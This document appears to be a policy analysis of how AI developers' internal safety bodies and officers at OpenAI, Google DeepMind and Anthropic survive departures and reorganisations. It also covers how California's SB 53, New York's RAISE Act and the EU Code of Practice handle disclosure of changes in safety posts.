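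The 10% chance of a reorganisation may be too low an estimate for a safety team at OpenAI. TNW counts three safety structures that the company has disbanded since 2024: Superalignment, AGI readiness (which advised on whether OpenAI and the world were prepared for human-level AI) and preparedness. OpenAI disputes that it disbanded the last. The SAG has outlasted the first two and still existed in October 2026, almost three years after its creation. Its survival is some evidence that a committee written into a framework is harder to dissolve than a team, but weaker evidence that the committee keeps its knowledge, because all the original members may have left.

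### When the members who object leave

A committee can lose every member willing to object even if all its seats stay filled. If two of the seven members are willing to oppose a launch, and they leave at the same rate as their colleagues, the chance of losing both in a year is again 9%. But objectors may well leave sooner, because they get tired of losing arguments or because leadership doesn't renew their terms. If each has a 50% chance of leaving, the chance of losing both rises to 25%. Leadership can then fill the seats with more agreeable people, and the change won't be visible in quorum or attendance records.

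This objection is a good reason not to treat a quorum as proof that a safeguard works. It also applies to a single officer, since a company can replace a stubborn officer with a compliant one. If more than one member is willing to object and the chair can't overrule them, a committee has some advantage because management has to replace several people to silence it. On the SAG, the chair's power to make final decisions weakens that advantage.

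Voting records would help outsiders, or at least directors, notice the change. They could show whether members ever disagreed, whether disagreement stopped after particular people left, and whether leadership reappointed those who had dissented. OpenAI's promise to document the SAG's decision and reasoning doesn't clearly cover any of this. If six members opposed a launch and the chair supported it, OpenAI could keep its promise by recording the chair's reasoning without mentioning the other six.

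Counting votes, however, would take a long time to reveal much. Suppose at least one member dissented from 20% of a committee's recommendations until two members left. Even if the underlying rate stayed the same, there would be about a 17% chance of no dissents in the next eight recommendations, and about a 1% chance of none in the next 20. At the pace of OpenAI's major releases in 2025, 20 recommendations would take about two years. A fall in dissent could also have a good cause, such as staff fixing problems before the committee met.

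Written dissents would be more informative, because a reader could check the argument without waiting for a pattern. If a member wrote that a biology test had underestimated a model and a later test confirmed it, the board would learn something about both the member and the colleagues who disagreed. But members may soften their objections, or leave them unwritten, if the executive who renews their terms will read them. Sending dissents directly to the board's committee would reduce that pressure, though the executive would probably still hear who had objected.

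A dissent would also help whoever takes the seat next. The new member would know which doubt the committee had set aside, and could ask whether anyone had resolved it.

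## Google DeepMind's safety councils under changing leadership

Google DeepMind divides its safety review among at least four bodies, whereas OpenAI puts most of its review in one advisory group. In August 2026, DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, gave up day-to-day management. About a month later, Google moved some 90 people who assess AI risks from DeepMind to the division that handles Google's lobbying. The councils appear to have kept their chairs, but they may have lost some of the staff and executives they relied on.

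### What each body can decide

In March 2026, Google DeepMind's *Responsibility & Safety* page listed Lila Ibrahim, the chief operating officer, and Helen King, the vice president for responsibility, as co-chairs of the Responsibility and Safety Council (RSC). The council evaluates research, projects and collaborations against Google's AI Principles, a published statement of how the company intends to develop AI, and advises the teams doing the work.

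The AGI Safety Council analyses extreme risks from artificial general intelligence (AGI) and recommends safety measures (Dragan, Shah and colleagues, 2025, *Taking a responsible path to AGI*). AGI means AI at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks. Shane Legg, a DeepMind co-founder and its chief AGI scientist, leads the council. The council was still working out its methods in spring 2024, when Google DeepMind advertised for an *AGI Safety Manager*. This would be the council's first operational employee, who would write analyses for it and help define how it operated.

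Among Google DeepMind's safety councils, only the Launch Review forum has a publicly documented power to approve launches. Google's *Progress Report* (February 2026) states that the forum "approves model releases", while products built on the models go through separate reviews. Google does not name the forum's chair or members.

The AGI Futures Council is the most senior of the four. It consists of senior Google managers and directors of Alphabet, Google's parent company, and makes recommendations to Alphabet's board and to management. Its agenda includes technical safety, "scientific moonshots" and spreading AI's benefits.

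| Body | Known leaders or members | Published decision right |
|---|---|---|
| Responsibility and Safety Council | Lila Ibrahim and Helen King, co-chairs | Evaluates work and advises teams |
| AGI Safety Council | Shane Legg, leader | Recommends safety measures |
| Launch Review forum | Not published | Approves model releases |
| AGI Futures Council | Senior Google managers and Alphabet directors | Recommends to the board and management |

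Google does not appear to have explained publicly how the four bodies relate to each other. Its February report covers the Launch Review forum and the AGI Futures Council, and DeepMind's web page covers only the other two. This may be because the two documents are written for different readers, but it makes it hard to tell whether a warning from Legg's council could stop a launch.

### From a test result to a launch

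DeepMind's policy on severe risks, the Frontier Safety Framework, sets Critical Capability Levels, which are thresholds at which its most advanced models could pose such risks without extra protection. In a report for the OECD, Google (2025) wrote that staff run "early warning evaluations" with an alert threshold below a Critical Capability Level, so that the alert comes before a model can reach that level between two rounds of tests. If models are improving faster than expected, staff can test more often or move the alert threshold.

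An alert leads to a response plan. If the model has reached a Critical Capability Level, staff also prepare a safety case. Risk assessments end in "explicit determinations of risk acceptability", according to the announcement of the framework's third version (Google DeepMind, 2025). The table shows these steps in order and what Google has left unexplained.

| Step | What happens | What is unclear |
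|---|---|---|
| Testing | Staff run early warning evaluations, sometimes with outside evaluators | Who decides that a borderline result counts as an alert |
| Reporting | Outside evaluators' results go periodically to the internal team and "governance groups" | Which groups receive them, and whether they do so before a launch |
| Response | Staff draw up a plan, which may involve more tests or protections | Who has to approve the plan today |
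| Safety case | An internal governance body judges whether the protections are adequate | Which body this is for a given model |
| Launch | The Launch Review forum approves the release | Whether it can approve a model over a council's objection |

The last two steps matter most. If one body judges the safety case and the Launch Review forum then makes its own decision, either can stop a dangerous model. But the forum may be the body that judges the safety case, and the two councils might then only advise it. Suppose the AGI Safety Council thought the biology tests behind a safety case were too weak, while the forum was satisfied. The launch would wait if the council judged the safety case, but it could go ahead if the forum did.

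Google launched Gemini 3 in November 2025 and published a report on how it had tested the model against the framework's thresholds. Google later wrote that the report also covered "why we ultimately deemed it safe to deploy", but did not specify there which body "we" referred to.

### Who decides under the Frontier Safety Framework

Google DeepMind has issued four versions of its Frontier Safety Framework in just under two years, according to its *Frontier Safety* page. Under the first version, published in May 2024 (Google DeepMind, 2024), staff would write a response plan after an alert. The company does not appear to have assigned any particular body to approve the plan.

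In February 2025, Google DeepMind adopted a second version of the framework that was much clearer (Google DeepMind, 2025). It required "appropriate" governance bodies to review and approve response plans, and gave three examples: the AGI Safety Council, the RSC and Google's Trust and Safety Compliance Council. The AGI Safety Council would also periodically review how the company was implementing the framework. These powers were stronger than the advisory ones described on DeepMind's web page, but because the three bodies were only examples, Google could still choose which body approved a plan.

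Version 3.0 of the Frontier Safety Framework, in September 2025, extended safety case reviews, which had covered external launches, to some large-scale uses of models inside the company. The change addressed models that could greatly speed up AI research, since such models might be dangerous even if Google never released them.

The current version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, 3.1, took effect in April 2026. It has a new governance section, but *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis in the Frontier Risk newsletter, calls the section "thin" and finds that the framework still relies on internal judgement with little external accountability. A designated internal governance body must approve the safety case before broad deployment, according to *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework*, a summary by the policy archive ConductAtlas.

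That rule assigns approval to a body rather than to an officer like Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, so a change of chair should not require an amendment. If the framework leaves the choice of body open, abolishing a council would not require one either, because Google could designate another body. However, Google could use the same freedom to move approvals away from a council that kept objecting, and outsiders would see no change in the text.

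### The change at the top

On August 5, 2026, Google published *The next chapter of our AI momentum* (Pichai and Hassabis, 2026), which contains messages to DeepMind's staff from Hassabis and Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai. They announced that Hassabis would become chair of DeepMind and chief scientist of Alphabet while continuing to run Isomorphic Labs, Alphabet's drug discovery company. Hassabis wrote that AGI felt "close at hand" and that he wanted time to focus on the big picture. He would still advise DeepMind's leaders.

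Koray Kavukcuoglu, previously DeepMind's chief technology officer, took over as senior vice president, reporting to Pichai. He oversees Gemini's development, frontier research and the Gemini app. DeepMind no longer has its own chief executive (Nolan, 2026, *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*). A Google spokesperson told Reuters that Kavukcuoglu would have the final say on DeepMind's major decisions (Cai, 2026, *Inside the Google executive moves that led to its big AI reshuffle*).

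Kavukcuoglu took charge while Google was under pressure to release models faster. Gemini 3.5 Pro was about two months late, and in internal tests it lagged behind competitors' models in areas such as coding. Several senior researchers had left, and Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, was leaving to start a company. In his own message to staff, Kavukcuoglu prioritized speed and Gemini's development plan, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026).

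Neither Pichai nor Hassabis mentioned any of the safety councils, so staff and outsiders had to work out for themselves whether the councils' roles had changed. The announcement was short, so the omission is not evidence that Google weakened the councils.

### The responsibility team's move

At a staff meeting on August 6, Hassabis and Kavukcuoglu said that several nontechnical teams would move from DeepMind into Google's corporate structure. They also said that daily work at the laboratory would stay the same, Cai reports.

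Later that month the Wall Street Journal reported that one of the departing teams assessed AI's risks and effects on society. DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) reports that Google was moving the team of roughly 90 people to its global affairs organisation in early September. Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety*, which summarises the Journal's report, adds that the team's work included testing models for nuclear, biological and chemical risks and studying chatbots' psychological effects.

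That work overlaps with the Frontier Safety Framework, which covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks as well as harmful manipulation. So at least some people on this team probably produced evidence that DeepMind's councils needed, although Google's leaders had described the departing teams as nontechnical.

Team members worried that they would have less access to Gemini's developers and might no longer know which questions to ask. Some requested transfers to research teams staying in DeepMind, but the company refused. Google replied that the reshuffle would put its responsibility teams side by side and so improve "their ability to inform safety". Even by Google's account, the team informs decisions but does not make them, so its access to the developers is especially important.

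The reports do not name the research teams that stayed, but these very likely include the AGI Safety and Alignment team, DeepMind's main group for technical work on severe harms. *AGI Safety and Alignment Google DeepMind is hiring*, a recruitment post from 2025, says that team is responsible for developing and implementing the Frontier Safety Framework. If the team stayed, the people who apply the framework still work alongside Gemini's developers, but some of the specialists who test for biological and chemical risks now work in another division.

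It is less clear what happened to DeepMind's governance staff. Stanford's profile of Tom Lue lists him as DeepMind's vice president of frontier AI global affairs, overseeing its legal, policy and "frontier AI safety & governance teams". Some of DeepMind's safety governance teams therefore already shared an executive with its policy teams. If those governance teams were transferred, the change may have been smaller for them than for the scientists.

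### Whether global affairs is a worse home

Google gave almost the opposite reason when it moved Responsible AI teams from its research division into DeepMind in April 2024. It explained in *Building for our AI future* that the teams would be closer to where the company built its models. If that closeness was valuable in 2024, the 2026 transfer presumably has a drawback, unless Google has found another way to give the team access.

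A reasonable argument for the new arrangement is that the team no longer works for Kavukcuoglu, who has to deliver Gemini on time, so analysts can report bad news about a model without worrying about annoying the executive who wants to launch it. OpenAI took the opposite risk in July 2026 when it put its safety teams under a research executive.

But global affairs lobbies governments, and might prefer not to have an alarming study of Gemini in circulation while it argues against a new law. It is also further from the training runs, where a safety team can notice problems early. Google would get more of the benefit and less of the harm of this arrangement if it guaranteed that the team could access models and report findings directly to the councils. Google does not appear to have published either guarantee.

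RESIN, an earlier Google team that reviewed projects against the AI Principles, made a similar move in 2022 when it joined the compliance unit of global affairs. According to *Google Splits Up a Key AI Ethics Watchdog*, a Wired report, Google described this as "more centralized governance", while some members feared that their work would shift towards protecting the company. Google later split the team up. This is only one case, and the split may have had other causes, but it is a reason not to assume that the 2026 team will stay together in its new division.

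### How each body came through

| Body | Change of leader | Change in reporting line | Powers still in writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsibility and Safety Council | None announced | King's line may have changed if she moved with the responsibility team | Yes, as evaluation and advice |
| AGI Safety Council | None announced | Its support staff may have moved | Yes, as recommendations |
| Launch Review forum | Unknown, because Google has not named a chair | DeepMind's new head has the final say on major decisions | Yes, as approval of model releases |
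| AGI Futures Council | Unknown, because Google has not named a chair | None apparent | Yes, as recommendations |

The RSC kept the same co-chairs as King rose from senior director of responsibility in April 2025 to vice president by March 2026. But given her job, she plausibly led the transferred team or worked closely with it. If she moved too, one of the council's co-chairs now works outside DeepMind. That could make her more willing to challenge Kavukcuoglu, though she might also hear about problems later than she would inside DeepMind.

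Legg's council could have a similar problem with its support staff. In 2024 it sought a manager who would join DeepMind's Responsible Development and Innovation team, whose name suggests that it may have been part of the transfer. In that case the council would keep its leader and powers, and a list of chairs would not show that the people who prepare its papers work for the lobbying division.

The main uncertainty about the Launch Review forum is whether Kavukcuoglu can overrule it. He has the final say on major decisions, and releasing a flagship model is surely one. Hassabis may have had the same power as chief executive, in which case the reorganisation changed who held it but not the forum's position.

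Pichai and Hassabis both told staff in August that new models were coming. Steady launch approvals after the reorganisation would suggest that the change of leadership did not stall the forum's work, but they would not show that its reviews were as thorough as before, because a weakened forum could approve the same models just as quickly.

### Several committees, or a few people

The case for continuity is fairly good. No public document lists Hassabis as the chair of any of the four bodies, so his change of job left no known vacancy. He had also handed over much of Gemini's management long before. Cai reports that Kavukcuoglu had overseen model development for more than a year by August 2026, so the people reviewing launches were probably used to dealing with him. Having several bodies also means that one may catch a problem another misses.

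The committees may instead depend on a small group of executives. Legg leads the AGI Safety Council and is also the executive sponsor of the AGI Safety and Alignment team. SiliconANGLE reported in September 2025 that Anca Dragan, one of that team's leaders, had announced version 3.0 of the framework with King and Four Flynn. The people who write the rules, apply them and advise on the results therefore overlap or work closely together. This helps them share information, but they may also miss the same problems.

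Overlap also changes what a resignation does. Suppose each senior person has a 15% chance of leaving in a given year, independently of the others. If two people held Legg's two roles, the chance of losing both in the same year would be 0.15 × 0.15, or about 2%. With one person in both, it is 15%. Separate holders would make it more likely that at least one of the roles became vacant, at about 28%, but the remaining person could help the newcomer. (The 15% is illustrative.)

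A departure from DeepMind might also remove someone who could resist commercial pressure from the rest of Google. Reuters found in 2025 that Hassabis had worked against some projects that might have brought Alphabet new revenue, though his allies at Google denied that he neglected the business. As chair he can still advise Kavukcuoglu, but Google has not published any rule that lets him delay a model. This matters more if he used to intervene in launches, but there is no public record of him doing so on safety grounds.

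None of the safety councils' leaders is known to have left. If Ibrahim or King resigned, the RSC would still have a co-chair who knew its pending work. The AGI Safety Council has only one leader, and Google does not appear to have named a deputy.

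## Influence that belongs to individuals and not to posts

Demis Hassabis gave up day-to-day control of Google DeepMind in August 2026, but his successor, Koray Kavukcuoglu, would probably listen if Hassabis told him that a new model worried him. None of Google's published rules require him to. Hassabis co-founded the laboratory and shared a Nobel Prize in 2024, and Google can't transfer that history to the next person who holds his title.

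### Changing a decision without a right to decide

Executives need experts to tell them what the evidence means. If a biologist describes a borderline score as "probably noise" rather than "possibly a warning", that wording may determine whether the launch goes ahead before the chief executive has read the report. The German sociologist Max Weber described the same problem in government ministries in *Economy and Society* (1922), where he compared a politician facing trained officials to an amateur facing an expert. The politician can overrule the officials but rarely knows enough to do so with confidence.

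David Robinson probably had this kind of influence at OpenAI. He had no known power to approve or block a launch, but he led the drafting of the Preparedness Framework, and whoever drafts a rule affects the decisions that later depend on it.

The chief executive's trust can give a person more influence than a formal role. OpenAI's chief executive can overrule the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), so a trusted colleague who calls the night before a launch may have more effect than the group's written recommendation. The same colleague could persuade the chief executive that the group is being too cautious.

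A leader whose staff would follow them out of the company has influence too. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft in November 2023, during the staff revolt that helped bring Sam Altman back. One of them was Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, who had voted as a board member to fire Altman.

A safety researcher can also threaten to resign or speak out. The threat works if the company believes it and would lose more by ignoring it than by giving way, but carrying it out leaves the researcher with much less to bargain with. Tech Brew (2026) counted at least four prominent people who publicly quit OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI within a week in February 2026. They included Zoë Hitzig, an OpenAI research scientist who resigned over advertising in ChatGPT after the rollout had begun, and Mrinank Sharma, a senior safety researcher at Anthropic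 who posted a letter about his resignation. Public resignations may make a company take the next threat more seriously, but the people who resigned no longer take part in its internal discussions.

Employees can sometimes force leadership to back down without resigning. *How employees forced OpenAI’s president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) describes one such case, drawing on internal Slack messages. The dispute seems to have been about the company's politics rather than a dangerous model, so it is only indirect evidence that staff could stop a launch the same way.

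### What Weber thought a successor could inherit

Weber used the term "charisma" for the purest form of personal authority. People follow a prophet or a war hero because they believe that person has exceptional gifts, and the authority lasts only while they keep believing. Weber meant charisma as a simplified type that real cases only approximate, and few AI safety researchers fit it closely. He also asked what happens to the followers when such a leader is gone, and that question applies to safety teams.

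His answer was that the followers try to turn the leader's authority into something permanent. The leader's staff have the strongest reason to do so, because their own positions depend on it. They first need a successor, and Weber described six ways of finding one:

- searching for a person with particular signs, as Tibetan Buddhists do for a new Dalai Lama
- consulting an oracle or drawing lots
- letting the old leader name someone
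- letting the leader's closest staff name someone
- passing the authority to a relative
- attaching it to an office through a ritual, as consecration does for a priest

Weber used the term "charisma of office" for authority that comes from a position rather than from the person who holds it. Believers can accept a sacrament from a priest they despise, because its validity comes from the priesthood. This makes the authority much more durable, but the holder no longer has to be remarkable.

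Modern organisations go further and replace the ritual with rules. In Weber's account of bureaucracy, officials do not own their posts, and they keep written files that their successors can use. A company can therefore hand over powers, duties and records, but not charisma, which Weber thought people could awaken and test in someone but not teach.

| Source of influence | What a company can pass on | What leaves with the person |
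|---|---|---|
| Expertise | Test data, reports and reasons for past decisions | A sense of which results to distrust |
| The chief executive's trust | A guaranteed meeting before each launch | The chief executive's readiness to be persuaded |
| A team's loyalty | The staff and the budget | The staff's willingness to follow |
| A threat to resign or speak out | Legal protection and a route to the board | The reputation that makes the threat costly |

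In 2024, Sam McCandlish handed the post of Responsible Scaling Officer at Anthropic to Jared Kaplan, a fellow co-founder. The public evidence suggests the handover went smoothly, but Kaplan already had his own standing, so it doesn't show that colleagues respect the post itself. Appointing a competent person whom colleagues didn't already know would be a better test.

### Three OpenAI teams and their leaders

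OpenAI has ended three teams closely associated with their leaders: Superalignment, AGI Readiness and Mission Alignment. None had a published right to approve or block a launch.

OpenAI's Superalignment team had the most generous promise. When OpenAI announced the team in July 2023, it set a goal of solving the main technical problems of controlling superhuman AI within four years and pledged 20% of the computing power it had secured by then. This was a smaller commitment than 20% of everything it would later buy. The announcement included no way to enforce the pledge.

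Jan Leike, who led the team with Sutskever, wrote when he resigned in May 2024 that the team had been "struggling for compute" in recent months, according to Lawfare. The journalist Jeremy Kahn reported that month, citing people familiar with the team, that it had never received its 20% of compute. Sutskever's relationship with Altman had presumably suffered after the vote to fire Altman, which might help explain the team's difficulties, but Leike did not give that as the reason.

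OpenAI said it would integrate the team's work into its wider research. The Verge reported that John Schulman, another co-founder, would take over Leike's responsibilities, according to a copy of the article on Techyes. Schulman left in August, less than three months later. Fortune (2024) lists him among eight safety researchers whose departures followed those of Sutskever and Leike. The others may have left out of loyalty or because they had the same complaints. Either way, the company lost much of the knowledge that a new leader would have needed. Leike had joined Anthropic in May to lead similar research, so a competitor gained some of the expertise that OpenAI lost.

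AGI Readiness had a weaker formal position. Its leader, Miles Brundage, held the title of senior adviser, and OpenAI does not appear to have promised the team any fixed resources. Brundage resigned in October 2024 after more than six years at the company, and OpenAI disbanded the team at the same time, according to Obsolete's *End of an Era*. He had publicly disagreed with Altman by arguing for cooperation with China on AI safety. He cited limits on what he could publish as one reason for leaving.

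Brundage wrote in his farewell post that the team's economic researchers would move under OpenAI's new chief economist and that the rest would join other teams. He was also arranging to transfer some projects to Joshua Achiam's new Mission Alignment team. But Futurism reported that Rosie Campbell, a safety researcher who had been at OpenAI for almost three and a half years, soon resigned and told colleagues that Brundage's exit had prompted her decision.

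Mission Alignment had a broad task and little visible power. Altman had announced that Achiam would work across the company to get its culture and other conditions right for its mission. The team lasted 16 months. OpenAI then distributed its work among other groups in February 2026, according to Intelligibberish's *The People Building AI Keep Quitting and Warning Us* (2026). Any projects the team had inherited from Brundage therefore had to move to another group for the second time in under two years.

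| Team | What OpenAI promised | What happened to the leader | Where the work went |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superalignment | 20% of the computing power secured by July 2023 | Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024 | Wider research, with Schulman taking Leike's duties |
| AGI Readiness | No public pledge of resources | Brundage resigned in October 2024 | The chief economist, Mission Alignment and other teams |
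| Mission Alignment | A role across the whole company | Achiam became chief futurist, then left in July 2026 | Other groups |

Only the first two cases fit the explanation that the teams ended because they lost their leaders, since Achiam was still at OpenAI when Mission Alignment ended. Even in those two cases, the leaders may have resigned because their teams were losing resources. Leike's complaint about computing power suggests that Superalignment was in trouble before he left.

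A simpler explanation for all three cases is that OpenAI could end these teams without changing who had to approve a launch. Some of the disbanded teams' research may have continued well elsewhere in the company, but outsiders have no good way to check.

### Robinson's case for redundancy

Robinson explained his resignation in an essay for The Atlantic in October 2026, which Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes at length. OpenAI usually releases a system, looks for problems and then improves its protections. He argued that this approach "guarantees periodic failures", and that the failures grow as the systems become more capable.

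He wanted AI developers to work more like nuclear power plants or busy airports, with "layers of redundancy" and slow, careful planning, so that one person's mistake could not cause a disaster. He wrote that he had never met a colleague at OpenAI who had experience keeping aircraft or reactors safe.

Robinson's proposal was mainly about engineering and planning, but it also applies to knowledge that only one employee has. According to 爱范儿, Robinson argued that safety could not depend on individual heroes repairing damage afterwards. He also cited a warning by Paul Christiano, a board member of the OpenAI Foundation, that rapid progress could soon lead to an irreversible loss of control. If Christiano is right, the company might not get a second attempt.

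Robinson considered whether he should have stayed to fight for changes in staffing and culture. He wrote that he and his colleagues were "so busy sprinting" that they seldom had time to consider big changes, and he concluded that stronger incentives for safety had to come from outside the company. This is useful evidence about the limits of personal influence because Robinson had more influence than most employees, but it is his own account of his departure. He acknowledged hiring a public relations firm, though he wrote that the decision to speak was his alone. Online critics complained that former employees discover their consciences after making their money.

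OpenAI replied that it was strengthening security in its research and testing, expanding its work with outside evaluators and improving live monitoring. Spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the company pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down. It did hold one back that same week, shelving the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model failed the company's own safety tests, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*.

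That decision shows OpenAI can stop a launch when its tests find a problem. Robinson was more worried about problems that tests or staff miss. The measures in OpenAI's reply would add some of the redundancy he wanted, especially if outside evaluators test models independently. But the reply did not address his complaint that the company lacked people with experience in other dangerous industries.

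### Champions in hospitals

Hospitals often rely on "champions", staff who persuade colleagues to adopt a safer practice and may have no authority over them. For *The role of the "champion" in infection prevention* (2009), Damschroder and colleagues interviewed staff at 14 American hospitals and found that one well-placed champion could introduce a new technology, but changing people's behaviour took more than one. Simply appointing someone as a champion did not work. The successful champions tended to be people who already cared about the practice.

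This supports the view that a person can achieve little through a title alone. It also suggests that the hardest safety work to do alone is changing colleagues' habits, such as getting engineers to report awkward results early.

*Is Sustainability Possible?* (Scheirer, 2005) reviewed 19 studies of whether North American health programmes continued after their initial funding ended. Having a champion was one of five factors that helped them last. Another was a good fit with the organisation's existing mission and procedures, so these programmes did not depend on champions alone.

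Neither work isolates what happens when a champion leaves, and studies of this seem scarce. A good study would compare infection rates over a year or two at hospitals that lost a champion and similar hospitals that kept theirs. It would also have to check whether the programmes were already failing before the champions left. The same study would be harder at an AI developer, because a hospital can count infections every month, while a developer may make only a few difficult launch decisions a year and may never learn whether they were right.

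### A champion, a post or both

Whether a champion protects a company better than a post depends largely on how long the champion stays. Suppose, for illustration, that a champion with no formal power stops 60% of unsafe launches and has a 30% chance of leaving each year, after which the company stops 10%. Any ordinary officer in a well-designed post stops 30%. If the champion holds that post, the company stops 60% while they stay and 30% after they leave.

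| Time from now | Champion without a post | Post with an ordinary holder | Champion in the post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 60% | 30% | 60% |
| 1 year | 45% | 30% | 51% |
| 3 years | 27% | 30% | 40% |
| 5 years | 18% | 30% | 35% |

The champion who holds no formal post does better than the ordinary officer at first but falls behind during the third year. If models become more dangerous each year, the champion's protection will be weakest when the risk is highest.

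People who favor relying on champions would dispute that an ordinary officer stops 30% of unsafe launches. If a post without a respected holder stops only 5%, the champion is better throughout. The two positions differ mainly on this point, and the three OpenAI teams don't settle it, because none of them held a decision right whose effect outsiders could observe after the leader had left.

Personal influence has other drawbacks that the percentages don't measure. An auditor can check whether an officer signed a Risk Report, but not whether the chief executive would have taken a worried colleague's call. A champion who stays silent breaks no rule, so the company cannot hold them responsible for failing to object. Champions can also be wrong, and when one blocks a safe model through an informal conversation, colleagues have no written decision to challenge.

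Still, somebody has to persuade a company to create a strong post, and influential people are better placed to do this than a new officer. Such people can therefore try to get a rule adopted while executives still listen to them. Robinson did something like this with the Preparedness Framework, which was still OpenAI's framework when he left.

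## What outsiders can learn about who holds a safety post

David Robinson explained his departure from OpenAI in a national magazine. Most changes in safety posts become public less directly, and outsiders sometimes learn of them only months later. No law examined here clearly requires an AI developer to announce that a safety officer has left.

### How long the news has taken

The table shows how five facts about safety posts at Anthropic and OpenAI became public, and lists a sixth that had not become public by early December 2026.

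| Change | How outsiders learned of it | Approximate delay |
|---|---|---|
| Jared Kaplan becomes Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO), October 2024 | Company announcement alongside a policy update | None apparent |
| Aleksander Mądry leaves OpenAI's preparedness post, July 2024 | Leak to a news outlet | A week |
| Joaquin Quiñonero Candela leaves the same post, March 2025 | His LinkedIn profile | Three weeks |
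| Sandhini Agarwal starts leading OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group (SAG), February 2025 | A spokesperson's answer to a reporter | Two months |
| OpenAI still wants a head of preparedness after Candela | Job advertisement, December 2025 | Nine months after he left |
| Someone succeeds Agarwal as SAG chair | Not yet public | More than four months since she left OpenAI |

Anthropic's announcement was the fastest, but it was voluntary. The company also keeps a dated public log of changes to its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). The October 15, 2024 entry covers the company's lapses and planned safeguards at length but does not mention the new officer. The log tracks the policy's text, which does not name the officer, so anyone relying on it would have missed the 2024 handover and could miss the next one.

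Candela's LinkedIn post appeared on April 14, 2025, the day OpenAI released GPT-4.1, so outsiders had no chance before the launch to ask who was running preparedness. The outlet Obsolete reports that OpenAI published its new Preparedness Framework on April 15, shortly after Obsolete asked for comment.

The job advertisement showed that OpenAI wanted to fill Candela's post. Outsiders had known since April that he was gone, but they could not tell whether OpenAI had abolished the post. An advertisement doesn't show when a vacancy began, however. A leak can be much faster, but it depends on an employee who is willing to risk their job.

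These delays probably make disclosure look better than it is, because they leave out changes that never became public. Anthropic could have replaced Kaplan in 2025 without anyone outside the company knowing, although there is no evidence that it did.

A delay matters most if the company launches a model in the meantime. OpenAI averaged about 0.8 major releases a month while it had no named head of preparedness. If releases came at random at that rate, the chance of at least one during a delay of *t* months would be:

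1 − e^(−0.8*t*)

That gives a chance of about 42% for three weeks and 80% for two months. The true chances are somewhat lower because releases bunch together, as gpt-oss and GPT-5 did in August 2025.

### California's SB 53

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) places its main duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train very large models. Each must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and comply with it. The framework must describe, among other things, how the company approaches "internal governance practices", but the law does not require it to name the people responsible.

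If the company makes a "material modification" to the framework, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The law does not define "material modification" (DLA Piper, 2025). A change of safety officer would probably not count, because a framework that requires the officer's approval can keep the same wording whoever holds the post.

If a company's framework promised that the head of safety would work outside the research division, the company would have to amend the framework and explain why before merging a safety post with a research post. A company whose framework did not mention reporting lines would have nothing to amend, so the law gives companies a reason to describe their governance vaguely.

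A vacancy is less clear-cut. If a framework requires an officer's approval for every launch and the post is empty, launching anyway would breach the framework, and therefore SB 53. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about compliance, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. These rules could stop the launch or lead to a penalty afterwards, but they don't require the company to announce that the officer has left.

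Williams and Freund note that Anthropic uses a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to meet its statutory duties. The better-known RSP may therefore not be the policy that matters legally. If Anthropic removed the RSO from the RSP, the 30-day rule might not apply unless the compliance framework also relied on that post. Anthropic has promised to log all changes to the RSP, so the public should still see the amendment, but this promise is voluntary.

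### New York's RAISE Act

New York came closer to regulating the post itself. The first version of its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, signed in December 2025, required a developer's safety protocol to cover the "designation of senior personnel responsible for oversight", according to A&O Shearman's *New York enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. The developer had to publish the protocol but could redact parts to protect employees' privacy, so it might have been able to withhold the names of these personnel.

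An amendment removed that requirement. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, an alert from the law firm Wiley, reports that the governor signed the amendment on March 27, 2026, and Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains that it brought the act closer to California's law. The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* now requires large developers to describe their internal governance practices "in detail", but not to designate senior personnel. The act takes effect on January 1, 2027.

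The amended act does require a large developer to give a new state office the names and contact details of three people, in order, who can answer the government's questions. The developer must renew this statement every two years, or sooner if the information materially changes. It faces a penalty of $1,000 a day if it fails to file or to correct false information.

New York will require developers to name a primary contact and two backups for official inquiries, but not a backup for the person who approves a dangerous model. The contacts could be lawyers with no part in safety decisions. The office will publish a list of developers that have filed, without the contact details.

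The state could probably still require notice of a vacant safety post without a new law, because the act allows the office to consider additional reporting or publication requirements that would help safety and transparency. The office might object that the legislature had just dropped the rule on senior personnel.

Both states set much firmer deadlines for reporting accidents. A developer has 15 days to report a critical safety incident in California and will have 72 hours in New York. So the states will learn of certain serious failures quickly, but may not know that the person responsible for preventing them left months earlier.

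### The EU Code of Practice

The EU's Code of Practice is a voluntary way for developers to comply with the AI Act. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed it in 2025. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of the code has more detailed rules on responsibility than either state law. A signatory's framework must describe who is responsible for assessing and reducing systemic risks, the large-scale risks posed by the most advanced models.

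The chapter separates four jobs:

- overseeing the whole process, usually through a board committee
- owning the risks, which falls to executives who run activities such as research or products
- supporting and monitoring the process, including risk assessments
- giving the board assurance that the process is adequate

A company can assign these jobs as it chooses, but it is presumed to have complied only if the executive who does the monitoring does not also run research or product development. Smaller companies get a simpler rule.

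This affects combined posts. Mia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, could be one of the executives who own the risks, but the presumption would not cover her as the monitor. The same would apply to Kaplan if he still holds both his posts and Anthropic counts the RSO as its monitor. Either company could assign the monitoring to another executive or defend a different arrangement to the AI Office, the EU body that supervises these developers.

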